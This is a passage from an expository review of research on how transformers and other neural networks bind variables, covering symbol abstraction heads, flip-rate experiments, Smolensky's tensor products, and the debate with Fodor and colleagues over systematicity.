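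In the later layers, retrieval heads turn the symbol back into a word. They attend from the end of the text to "bread", the first word of the incomplete example, and copy it into the output. If the predicted symbol had been B, they would have attended to "cloud".

To test this account, the researchers patched between two texts that have the same answer. The first is the ABA text above. The second, "river cup cup", "stone lamp lamp", "cloud bread", follows ABB, so its next word is also "bread". The complete examples in both texts end with "cup" and "lamp", but these words stand for A in the first text and B in the second. If a head's output at these final words carries only the words, copying it from the second text to the first should change nothing. If it carries the symbol, the model should complete "bread cloud" by the ABB rule, making "cloud" more likely, though it is wrong in both texts.

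The copied outputs had this effect for a few heads in the early layers at the third words, and for others in the middle layers at the end of the text. The researchers identified the retrieval heads by swapping the last two words of the text while keeping the rule. When they switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. When they instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model for the same result. The patching and the removals each used only 20 prompts, but the removals had a very large effect.

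The symbols aren't completely abstract. The outputs of the first two groups were similar mainly when they shared a symbol, but also to some extent when they shared a word. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a language model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter, as people's does. The symbolic induction heads were also nearly the same heads that produce function vectors, which represent a task the model has inferred from examples. Their output might therefore mean "repeat the first word" as much as "the next item is A".

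Two features of transformers could favour this arrangement. Attention compares tokens directly, and it keeps queries and keys separate from values, which resembles using a variable's name to fetch its contents. Yang and colleagues left open how much these features contribute.

### Varying the training data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) addressed this question by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Each text had one complete example and the first two words of another, and the network had to supply the last word. Their standard network was a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, with about 90 million weights.

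The network developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but it applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. It held the two words of the incomplete example in separate parts of the final vector. Over the following layers, it rotated these parts or left them unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the right word ended up where the output is read. The experiments therefore concern how a network comes to represent A and B, but not how a large model uses the symbols afterwards.

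Li and Webb's main measure is the flip rate. They averaged the vectors at the third word over 1,000 ABA texts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB texts made from the same words. Call these averages e_A and e_B, and let z be the vector at the third word of a new ABA text. At every layer, they made the replacement

z → z − e_A + e_B.

For the text "cup river cup bread cloud", the network should then answer "cloud" instead of "bread". For ABB texts they made the opposite change. The flip rate is the share of test texts on which the network gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. The test uses the same logic as Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of binding IDs. A high flip rate means that one change works for any word, so the network must represent the symbol separately from the word. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network might represent the symbol differently for different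 words.

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. They usually measured the flip rate when the network's accuracy first reached 95 per cent.

| What varied in training | Low variety | Flip rate (%) | High variety | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training texts | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 50 | 0 | 500 or more | close to 100 |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
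| Words that always have one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |

The first row is the least informative, because networks with few training texts learned those texts but failed on new ones, so they hadn't learned the task by any method. With a vocabulary of 100 words and two rules, the network generalised to new texts but still had a flip rate of only 5 per cent. It had found some other solution, perhaps by learning about each word separately. Going from two rules to ten also lengthened the examples from three words to five, so the number of rules may not be the only cause of the difference.

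In the last row, half of the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could identify the rule from the third word alone. Accuracy on ordinary test texts was nearly perfect. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that words seen only as A in training now appeared as B. With 100 words in the vocabulary, the network failed on these texts. With larger vocabularies it succeeded, even though the shortcut was still available in training. Memorising the roles of thousands of words may be harder than learning to compare two words.

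A network trained on data with little variety could also develop the symbol later. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the flip rate stayed low long after accuracy had levelled off, then rose sharply. With 50 words, the rise took about 6.5 times as many training steps as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. The program model's training had similar phases, but here the early solution was already accurate, so the network changed its method with little accuracy left to gain.

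A much smaller transformer, with half a million weights, skipped the early statistical solution. Its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it first became accurate on the 50-word vocabulary. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution. If so, larger networks do not always develop symbols sooner.

### Altered transformers and networks without attention

Li and Webb then removed the features of transformers that seemed to favour symbols, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. One version had separate feed-forward weights for each position in the text. Another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. In a third, a small network replaced the dot product that compares queries with keys, and the flip rate averaged about 90 per cent.

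The most surprising result came from a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention that is similar in approach to the networks of 1988. Its four layers processed the vectors for all the words, joined into one. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five training runs, although it needed about 40,000 steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. It also responded to words with fixed roles in the same way. Li and Webb don't know how it represents the symbols, since it has no attention heads to examine.

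This shows that attention is unnecessary, at least for texts of five words, but architecture may still matter. All of these networks gave a word the same starting vector wherever it appeared, and scored possible answers by comparing the final vector with those starting vectors. A network built this way can name a word by reproducing its vector, and what it learns about copying one word can carry over to others. Marcus's copying networks had no such sharing between output units. Li and Webb didn't remove the shared vectors, which may be one reason varied data had such consistent effects.

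The plain network also has a fixed number of input slots. It can compare the third word with the first because each always occupies the same slot, and it couldn't process a list of a hundred pairs without a larger input layer. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about memory that can't grow without changing the machine still applies to this network, but not to a transformer.

### What drives binding IDs

Li and Webb repeated the experiment with pairs of entities and attributes. Given a text such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". The texts in the experiment used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network had to find the answer in the text itself.

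They changed the vector at the last word, which names the person the question is about. They subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair, added the average for questions about the second, and counted how often the network gave the other person's attribute. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. Both the transformer and a plain network with eight layers gave the other person's attribute 100 per cent of the time.

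In the transformer, patching separated the step that finds a pair's position from the step that fetches its attribute. "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" both have the answer "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one text and second in the other. If copying a head's output at the last word from the first text to the second moves the answer towards "tall", the head must carry the pair's position. Two heads in the first layer had this effect. The heads that fetch the attribute were spread over several later layers.

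This is evidence for a code that means "the first pair" or "the second pair", as in the experiments on order indices. It's weaker evidence for the full account of binding IDs, in which the attribute carries a matching tag. Unlike Feng and Steinhardt, Li and Webb didn't swap tags at the attributes or shift the positions of the pairs. Every text had the same layout, so a network could also have used the fixed positions of the words.

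The flip rate again depended on variety. It was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five words and at or near 100 with every larger vocabulary. Five words allow at most 800 different texts, few enough for a network to memorise. When some words were always entities and the rest always attributes, the flip rate fell from 100 to 44 per cent. This fall is harder to explain than the one for patterns, because fixed roles don't reveal the answer. A network that has learned that "Alice" is always a name still has to work out which attribute is hers. If Li and Webb reversed the roles in this test too, some of the failures may have come from words in places where the network had never seen them.

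Ordinary text is closer to the condition with fixed roles, since "Alice" is almost always a person and "France" almost always a place. Yet Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested. The size of a real vocabulary may make up for the fixed roles, as it did with the patterns. Ordinary text also uses the same names in many relations, while Li and Webb's task used only one. Li and Webb didn't test large models, so the link between their results and the tags in LLaMA is still a hypothesis.

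### Law or accident

Li and Webb's results can support the view that systematic structure is lawful. Enough variety in the training data produced it in two tasks and in networks with very different designs. Some networks without enough variety developed it anyway if training continued. This looks like the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because it explains why gaps would disappear. As the number of words grows, one method that works for all of them becomes easier to learn than a separate method for each.

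But the experiments also show that the same architecture can have the structure or lack it. The same transformer had a flip rate of 5 per cent with 100 words and close to 100 per cent with 500, and both versions were accurate. This was Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint, that a network's architecture does not favour systematic wirings over unsystematic ones. Any guarantee of the structure has to come from the architecture together with the training data and the length of training. A defender of networks can accept this, since Hadley argued that a Classical architecture depends on background conditions too. But a single grammar covers every sentence from the start, while a network may work well for a long time before it has any general rule.

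A Classicist can also ask where the varied data came from. Li and Webb's texts came from a program that fills in A and B with words, and Griffiths and colleagues note that today's successful networks generally train on data from symbolic systems such as languages and computer code. Explaining the human mind this way could be circular, because one person's systematicity would be explained by that of other speakers. Griffiths and colleagues accept that symbolic systems describe the problems minds must solve, and propose that networks describe how minds approximately solve them.

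Whether a language model has a binding mechanism matters more than where the mechanism came from. A mechanism learned from data is as real as one an engineer built in, and researchers can test both in the same way with patching. But evidence about how a model binds one kind of pair doesn't automatically extend to another. A model might bind names to countries by a general method, handle some rarer kind of pair by something closer to a list, and score equally well on ordinary questions about both. Researchers can look for this difference by putting words in roles they seldom have, as Li and Webb did.

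## Tensor products: role-filler structure inside a single vector

Binding IDs and order indices rely on a transformer keeping a separate vector for every token, so each name and each country can have its own mark. Many networks of the 1980s had a cruder version of this arrangement. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven pools of input units, one for each letter in its input window. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compared such pools to the registers of a computer and considered them unnatural in a network. He proposed a way to represent a whole structure across a single set of units while preserving which filler has which role.

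Smolensky's work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but he didn't want a network that merely implements a symbol system. He wrote that such a network might run faster and survive hardware faults, but would be as brittle as the symbolic programs of the time.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

The method represents every filler and every role by a vector. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob be (0, 1), and let the role of the one who loves be (1, 0) and the role of the one who is loved be (0, 1). Fillers and roles can have the same numbers because they belong to separate sets of units. The method binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a grid called the tensor product, written filler ⊗ role. It represents the whole sentence by adding the grids.

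```
Alice ⊗ lover     Bob ⊗ loved      "Alice loves Bob"
    1 0               0 0                1 0
    0 0               0 1                0 1

Bob ⊗ lover       Alice ⊗ loved    "Bob loves Alice"
    0 0               0 1                0 1
    1 0               0 0                1 0
```

The two sentences have different grids, whereas adding the four original vectors without multiplying them gives (2, 2) for both. The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences, but it could be a third filler with a third role.

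To find out who loves, multiply the grid by the vector for the lover, (1, 0). In the grid for "Alice loves Bob", the first row gives 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 and the second gives 0·1 + 1·0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is Alice. The grid for "Bob loves Alice" gives (0, 1), which is Bob. Smolensky called this step unbinding. In general, if S is the sum of the products fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, then

S uⱼ = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · uⱼ) = fⱼ,

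where uⱼ is a vector whose dot product is 1 with role j and 0 with every other role. He proved that such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

Roles with similar vectors interfere with each other. If the loved role were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the grid for "Alice loves Bob" would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the lover's own vector would give (1, 0.6), which is Alice mixed with 0.6 of Bob. Multiplying it by (1, −0.75) would give (1, 0), without the interference, but the network would need to compute that vector. A network also needs at least n units to hold n linearly independent roles. With more roles than that, a tensor product gradually loses accuracy, whereas a full set of registers cannot hold another item.

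Multiplication alone doesn't solve every binding problem. If the same grid also holds "Carol loves David", it contains Alice and Carol as lovers and Bob and David as loved, and it would be identical if Alice loved David and Carol loved Bob. Smolensky described this confusion for pairs of letters, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised the same problem about features such as Mary-patient. More specific roles, such as the lover in the first fact, remove the ambiguity. Smolensky's method can build such a role by multiplying a vector for the fact by a vector for the slot, because the result of one binding can be used in another.

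### Why added tags need separate vectors

The added tags that Feng and Steinhardt found work only because "Alice" and "Bob" have separate vectors. If a network added the vectors at "Alice", "France", "Bob" and "Thailand" into one, the sum would contain the four items and their four tags. The sum would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, so no later step could recover who lives where.

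If the network multiplied each item by its tag before adding the results, it could keep the pairs apart. Unbinding the total with the first tag would return Alice and whichever country shared her tag, France in one case and Thailand in the other, so the tag would act as a role. Zhou's finding that a question's vector is roughly the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the slot doesn't conflict with this, since that vector has to specify only one fact and one slot.

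If a filler has 300 numbers and a role has 100, their tensor product is a grid of 30,000 numbers, far more than the few thousand in a language model's vector. A model could still use a compressed version of this grid if it never has to hold more than a few of the possible pairs at once.

### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin responded to earlier versions of the proposal in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991). They argued that a tensor product doesn't meet their requirement of constituent tokening. The numbers used above hide the difficulty, because the first column of each grid is simply the vector of whoever loves. That column is a register. Smolensky mainly had in mind roles that spread over many units. If the lover's role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved one's is (0.8, −0.6), the grid for "Alice loves Bob" becomes

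```
0.6   0.8
0.8  -0.6
```

No row or column is now Alice's vector or Bob's. Multiplying the grid by (0.6, 0.8) still gives (1, 0), so the network hasn't lost the information, but Alice's vector doesn't appear anywhere until something does that multiplication.

Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such parts can't explain what a system does. A sentence on a tape contains the word "Alice", so a rule can find the word and act on it. The parts of a tensor product exist only in the mathematical description, so Fodor and McLaughlin argued that they can't cause anything. They also objected that a vector has no unique division into parts. For example, (3, 2) is (1, 0) plus (2, 2), but also (3, 0) plus (0, 2).

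Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky on the second point. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents a machine from cutting it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A Classical machine finds the words because its design treats spaces as boundaries, just as a tensor product network finds the fillers because its design determines which roles to unbind. Guarini also answered the objection that a designer could just as easily build an unsystematic network. This is true of networks in general, but a network that represents aRb by adding products of fillers and roles can represent bRa with the same vectors and operations.

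Smolensky argued in his defence that a network doesn't need to handle the parts one at a time, as a rule-following program does. He held that the processing consists of many small interactions between units, which rules about symbols describe only approximately. Guarini explained why this matters for the charge of mere implementation. A Pascal program gives a complete account of what the computer will do, so the machine code beneath it only implements the program. In Smolensky's networks, a complete account exists only at the level of single units, while the patterns that represent Alice or the lover extend over many units. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that chemical explanations are legitimate even if physics is more precise. Guarini answered that physical detail is not why the symbol-level account of Smolensky's networks is incomplete, since it would be incomplete even on flawless hardware.

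The dispute continued for years. Smolensky's next reply ran to sixty-seven pages, according to *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997). *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997) described Smolensky's new position as the claim that the vectors encode Classical trees, and still rejected it. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* held that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample and others like it.

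These exchanges concerned networks that people had designed to use tensor products. In 1990, Smolensky thought learning methods were too weak for a network to learn to represent linguistic structure by itself. If that became possible, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how the network did it.

### Replacing a network's encoding with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, looked for tensor products in networks that were not designed to use them. They began with small networks that manipulate lists of up to six letters. One of these networks reads a list such as Q M Z, turns it into a single vector, and then writes Z M Q using only that vector.

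The researchers chose a set of roles, such as first, second and third, and fitted the equation

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to the network's vectors. The letters are the fillers. The fixed matrix W reshapes the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until E is as close as possible to the vector that the network itself produces for each list. The researchers then gave E to the part of the network that writes the answer and counted how often the whole answer was right.

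There was no guarantee that this would work, because the equation is very restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, it requires that

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z),

since every letter except V, M and Z cancels out. A network that gave each list an arbitrary vector would not obey this rule.

The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, such as second from the left and fourth from the right. With these roles, the equation led the reversing network to the right answer in at least 99.98 per cent of cases in each of ten training runs. Positions counted from the right did nearly as well, but positions counted from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. The researchers repeated the test on three list tasks and four kinds of network, including a plain network without attention. Positions from both ends gave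 an average accuracy of 0.973 in the worst combination and above 0.99 in all the others. Giving every letter the same role, which treats the list as an unordered collection, failed on all three tasks. Roles that identify a letter by its two neighbours did worse than positions from both ends, even though there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles, so the good fits don't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

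### Seven language models

A language model doesn't produce one vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop, the first place where information about the complete sentence is available. They used five layers from each of Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from this one vector. They then fitted the equation to the vectors and gave the equation's output to the same small transformer.

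| Text before the full stop | Word-for-word reconstruction from the model's own vector | Roles that worked best in the equation | Reconstruction from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | Typically above 85% | Position from both ends | About the same |
| Sentences like "The spy helped the poet" | 100% | Subject, verb, object | 100% |
| Sentences with varied structure, including passives | Typically above 50% | Position from both ends | Often much higher |

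The perfect score in the second row doesn't show that the models represent who did what to whom, because the subject in those sentences is always the second word and the object is always the fifth, which makes grammatical roles the same as positions. When the sentences varied in structure, positions worked much better than roles taken from a grammatical analysis, even after the researchers trained new readers to write out the grammatical structure instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order, which is weak evidence for roles such as lover and loved.

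In the third row, the reader often reconstructed more sentences from the equation's vectors than from the model's own. At GPT-OSS-20b's middle layer, it reconstructed 96 per cent from the equation's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors contain a tensor product structure with noise, and that the equation reproduces the structure without the noise. This is plausible, but the equation also has the advantage of starting from a correct list of words and positions, while the model's vector may have lost some of them. These tests also can't show that a language model uses the structure, since the reader is a different network.

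### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

The researchers addressed this last problem by having a language model use the equation's vectors. They gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. For each task they fitted one equation per layer. They then replaced the model's vectors with the equations' vectors for the whole variable part of the input, at every layer, and let the model write its answer. They did this for only one model because the computation took more than 3,000 hours on graphics processors.

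GPT-OSS answered 76 per cent of the syllogisms correctly, 94 per cent of the questions on putting a sentence into the passive, and more than 96 per cent in each of the other tasks. With the best roles, the equation's vectors changed accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

The roles that worked best were specific to each task, and the researchers wrote a program to assign them. In the Python task, a letter's role might be "second letter in the list assigned to x". The equation also assumed that the vector at each word holds that word and all the earlier ones, each with a role that depends on both the word being held and the word the vector is at. For example, in the vector at "lawyer", an earlier adjective has the role of a subject's adjective as seen from the object. Simpler roles worked less well, including a version in which each vector holds only its own word.

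### Moving "clever"

If the equation describes the vectors correctly, then researchers can change part of a sentence by changing one term in the sum. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", "clever" fills the role of the adjective that describes the subject. McCoy and colleagues subtract the term for "clever" in that role and add the term for "clever" as the adjective that describes the object:

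E′ = E − W(clever ⊗ subject's adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object's adjective).

They do this at every layer and at every word whose vector should change according to the equation. The model should then behave as if the text had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both terms come from the fitted equation, unlike the vectors used in activation patching.

The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average the model gave the intended answer in 90.3 per cent of cases. The table lists some of the edits. The figure for adjectives comes from moves in the opposite direction, from the object to the subject.

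| Edit | Intended answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Change which variable a Python function is applied to | 96 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause, such as "who helped the spy" | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2 |

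For sentences, a code for word order might have produced the same results. The researchers tested this with edits that followed word order but not sentence structure, and accuracy was low. GPT-OSS therefore uses grammatical structure in these tasks, even though the vectors at full stops mostly reflect word order.

They also repeated the edits, changing only the vectors at the word in question. Replacing one filler with another worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much less well. The model seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself, while information about its place in the structure extends over the later words.

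### Pairs left out of the fitting

A tensor product builds "clever as the subject's adjective" from one vector for the word and another for the role. A network could instead have learned an unrelated vector for each such combination, like the feature networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. The fitted equation could also fit such a network's vectors, since W can map different combinations to unrelated vectors.

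The researchers tested for this by leaving some pairs out of the fitting. For example, the fitting might exclude the letter C in third place, or the word "scientist" as a subject, although the network had met these pairs in its training. If the network has an unrelated vector for each pair, the equation cannot predict the missing ones. With n pairs missing from a list, it could do no better than assign the n remaining letters to the n remaining places at random, which is right with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three pairs.

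The equation did substantially better than this for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. It also did substantially better for the letter networks, except the standard transformer that interleaves the two ends of a list. These results are good evidence of role-filler independence, though the researchers had to add a penalty favoring simpler solutions to the fitting procedure.

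These results don't show that the networks can handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build regular codes only for the combinations it has seen. They point to earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. They illustrate the idea with a table that stores one vector per word, in which king minus man plus woman is close to queen. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, the table would have no sensible vector for it, however regular the others were.

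### Roles the researchers had to supply

The roles in the equation come from a program that labels each word of every input with its role. Assigning a role such as "second letter in the list assigned to x" requires matching the list to its variable, so the program has already done part of the binding. GPT-OSS has to do this matching from the text. The fit therefore describes the result of binding but not how the model produces it, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a feather without explaining how it grows.

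A good fit also doesn't show that the network distinguishes all the roles in the equation. A network that counts positions only from the left would fit equally well with roles that count from both ends, because W can discard the extra information. For a vector that holds one pair, a good fit doesn't distinguish multiplication from addition either. If every filler vector and every role vector has an extra 1 at the end, their grid contains the original filler and role, and W can pick those out and add them. The evidence for multiplication comes from vectors that hold several pairs, where simple addition would lose which filler goes with which role. Even there, a good fit can't show which binding scheme a network uses, because the equation covers a family of related schemes.

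The weakest fit to a whole representation came from sorting letters alphabetically, a task in which the order of the input doesn't matter. The best roles the researchers tried gave an accuracy of only 0.871 for the standard transformer, which sorted almost perfectly by itself. They may have tried the wrong roles, or the network may have only a rough version of the structure. In GPT-OSS, most of the edits in the table scored above the overall average of 90.3 per cent, so some of the others must have scored lower. A short symbolic program could solve all the tasks, and their sentences and problems were built from templates, so the experiments don't show how well any tensor product would fit ordinary prose.

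### What the edits mean for the 1990 objection

Fodor and McLaughlin claimed that the parts of a tensor product are not present and so can't cause anything. The edits count against the second claim, because GPT-OSS usually answers as if a word had moved when researchers subtract one term and add another. The choice of terms isn't arbitrary, because the equation uses the same filler and role vectors for every input, and edits based on word order alone mostly failed.

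A Classicist can reply that the edit changed the whole vector, and that the whole vector caused the new answer. The researchers subtracted the term, but the model itself may not treat that term as a unit. Unbinding, however, shows how a network could respond to one term alone. In the example with spread-out roles, multiplying the grid by (0.6, 0.8) gives Alice no matter whom she loves, so the result depends only on the term for the lover. Attention heads could perform this operation, because they compute their queries, keys and values by multiplying a vector by fixed matrices. McCoy and colleagues didn't test whether the heads in GPT-OSS do so, because they studied the vectors and not the processing.

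The first claim is partly a matter of definition, and no edit can refute it. If a part counts as present only when its own vector occurs somewhere in the network, a tensor product with spread-out roles doesn't contain its parts, and it fails the requirement of constituent tokening. If a part counts as present whenever later steps can read it out and respond to it separately, the edits are evidence that GPT-OSS meets the requirement, at least approximately, as McCoy and colleagues describe it.

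The objection also applies less well to a transformer than to the networks of 1990. Smolensky's method puts a whole sentence into one set of units, but GPT-OSS has a separate vector at "clever", and the edits to single words suggest that this vector carries most of the information that identifies the word. The fillers therefore come close to being present in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense. The roles are harder to locate because the model spreads them over the vectors of many words.

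## Whether these mechanisms are variable binding: the rival readings

The table divides the binding experiments into eight cases and grades the mechanism researchers found in each against the six requirements for role-filler structure. The grades don't cover everything the models can do, and "untested" means only that the experiments on that mechanism did not test the requirement.

| Mechanism | Role-filler independence | Argument structure | Causal use | Reassignment | Generality | Constituent tokening |
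|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs in short lists | met | failed | met | untested | partly met | partly met |
| Order index and lookback | met | failed | met | untested | partly met | partly met |
| Mixed retrieval from twenty groups | partly met | untested | met | untested | partly met | partly met |
| Relations and argument slots | partly met | partly met | met | untested | partly met | partly met |
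| Boxes whose contents change | partly met | partly met | met | partly met | partly met | partly met |
| Chains of variables in programs | met | partly met | met | untested | partly met | partly met |
| Symbols learned from varied data | partly met | untested | met | untested | partly met | untested |
| Tensor products in GPT-OSS | met | met | met | untested | partly met | partly met |

Binding IDs and order indices fail on argument structure because Alice and France share the same ID or index, which doesn't specify how they are related. The box results get intermediate ratings because models took the box into account when swapping contents but not when removing an object. GPT-OSS fully meets the argument structure criterion, but only within the template sentences that McCoy and colleagues used.

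Every mechanism meets the causal use requirement, since editing the internal vectors changed the answers as researchers had predicted. The last two columns do little to distinguish the mechanisms. Each one works with some new names or combinations but has a limit, such as a long list or an unfamiliar sentence form. Tokening gets nearly the same grade for every mechanism because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word but adds the tag or role to that vector.

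Most of the mechanisms also use a code that doesn't depend on the particular words. The first pair in a list gets the same tag whether it contains Alice or Carol, and the circuit for swapped boxes carries a position in the list. In lists, the code mostly represents order of mention, which changes when a writer rearranges the sentences. But in GPT-OSS it includes slots such as the subject's adjective, and edits based only on word order mostly failed.

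Nearly all the evidence comes from texts in which bindings never change, so it shows how models look up bindings but not how they update them. The networks were also trained differently. A small transformer trained only on programs, or only on ABA patterns, can reduce its errors further by finding a general method. Its results show what the architecture can learn. In pretrained language models, next-word prediction on ordinary text has produced the general method alongside cruder ones.

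### Four readings of the evidence

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma suggests that a network that binds systematically has implemented a classical symbol system, with the vectors as its hardware. McCoy and colleagues call this position implementationalism and attribute it to Fodor and Pylyshyn and to Marcus, who all wrote long before today's language models, so a defender needs evidence from newer experiments. The best evidence comes from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where the final token first holds a pointer to the right drink and only later the drink itself. A computer also reads a variable by finding its address and then fetching the contents. Wu, Geiger and Millière described the residual stream of their program-tracing network as an addressable memory for similar reasons.

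Imprecision doesn't refute the classical reading, because a computer with faulty chips may still be running a particular program, but errors that follow their own rule do count against it. If a model regularly drops the pill from Box 3 when the text removes a pill from Box 0, it isn't running the program "remove this object from this box".

McCoy and colleagues reject both implementationalism and eliminativism, the view that networks let us do without symbols altogether. They defend limitivism, an intermediate position that Smolensky proposed and named in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realise them only approximately. The edits to GPT-OSS worked in 90.3 per cent of cases, which is too often for symbols to be irrelevant and too seldom for an exact symbol system. As further support, McCoy and colleagues cite the finding that a small transformer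 reconstructed sentences better from their equation's vectors than from GPT-OSS's own.

They don't say which limit they mean, which could be unlimited training, unlimited network size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. This makes limitivism hard to refute, because a defender can explain any shortfall by saying the model is too far from the limit. A testable version would have to name the limit. If the limit is size, for example, the success rate of the same edits should rise with each larger model in a family and approach 100 per cent. McCoy and colleagues ran these edits on only one large model.

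Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, suggests how a transformer could use such approximate structure. Queries and keys would define the roles, values would carry the fillers, and attention would perform a soft version of unbinding, the step that recovers a filler from a tensor product. Attention returns a weighted mixture rather than a single item, so when two roles are too similar, the mixture contains both fillers and the model confuses the variables. This fits the near misses in the middle of long lists. Dhayalkar offers this account as a way to interpret transformers and proposes measures for testing it, so it is a hypothesis about these cases, not further evidence.

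A third reading accepts that thought can be language-like but denies that it needs classical symbols. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, calls a system language-like if its constituents can act as subject and predicate and combine into something like simple sentences, which can combine into complex ones. The Classical version adds that the representations and the operations on them are digital. Piccinini argues that evidence about nervous systems rules this version out for brains. He favours a Nonclassical language of thought, in which processing depends on syntactic structure and on many other features.

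Piccinini's argument is about neurons, so it doesn't establish how language models work, but his distinction applies to them. Binding tags fill a continuous region, and models confuse tags that lie close together. The axis that separates relations reflects what the relations mean as well as their order. Models find an item using both its place in the list and its name. A limitivist can treat these findings as departures from an ideal symbol system, while on a nonclassical reading they are part of how the system works. The two views overlap, because McCoy and colleagues allow that the deviations may help a network combine systematic rules with statistical knowledge. We could tell the views apart if models became more capable without their binding becoming less sensitive to content.

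Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, come closest to providing evidence that language models have a structure of their own. They used a task in which people learn the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy" from sets of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape. The word might apply, for example, to objects that are blue or small but not both. The best models of human learning on this task had been programs that search a library of logical operators for combinations that fit the examples. Language models matched the human data at least as well, but made different predictions about which rules people infer, so Loo and colleagues conclude that they are unlikely to be mere implementations of those programs. They suggest that a network might learn operators that resemble AND or NOT but work only in some domains or depend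 partly on content. The experiments test logical rules rather than binding, and compare behaviour rather than internal mechanisms.

In the programme for Leshinskaya and Webb's 2025 symposium, *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, Pavlick similarly argues that today's language models differ in important ways from the connectionist systems of the 1980s. She adds that researchers shouldn't assume that networks and traditional models of the mind are opposites.

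Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, who defend the language of thought, object to any reading that relies on tensor products. They argue that these products simulate compositional structure without preserving the identity of the original elements, and so give up role-filler independence. McCoy and colleagues found that one vector per filler and one per role usually predicted combinations left out of the fitting, which suggests that the elements do stay the same. The two groups apply different tests, since Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the element itself to be preserved inside the product, which is close to the separate requirement of constituent tokening. If the question is whether "clever" contributes in the same way in every role, the evidence from GPT-OSS supports McCoy and colleagues, except in arithmetic.

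The most sceptical reading is that models retrieve words by shortcuts that resemble binding. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) holds that transformers don't represent roles independently of their fillers, and that extensive training makes up for this as long as the combinations are familiar. Its example is an image generator, which tends to fail when a prompt asks for an unusual arrangement of objects. It accepts that attention changes the connections between units with the input, but argues that these changes also depend on the training data, so the binding isn't fully flexible.

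Several of the cases support this reading. The program-tracing network kept its rule of answering with the number on the first line. Networks that Li and Webb trained on a small vocabulary were accurate on ABA patterns without any general code for A and B. CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B often removed an object regardless of the box.

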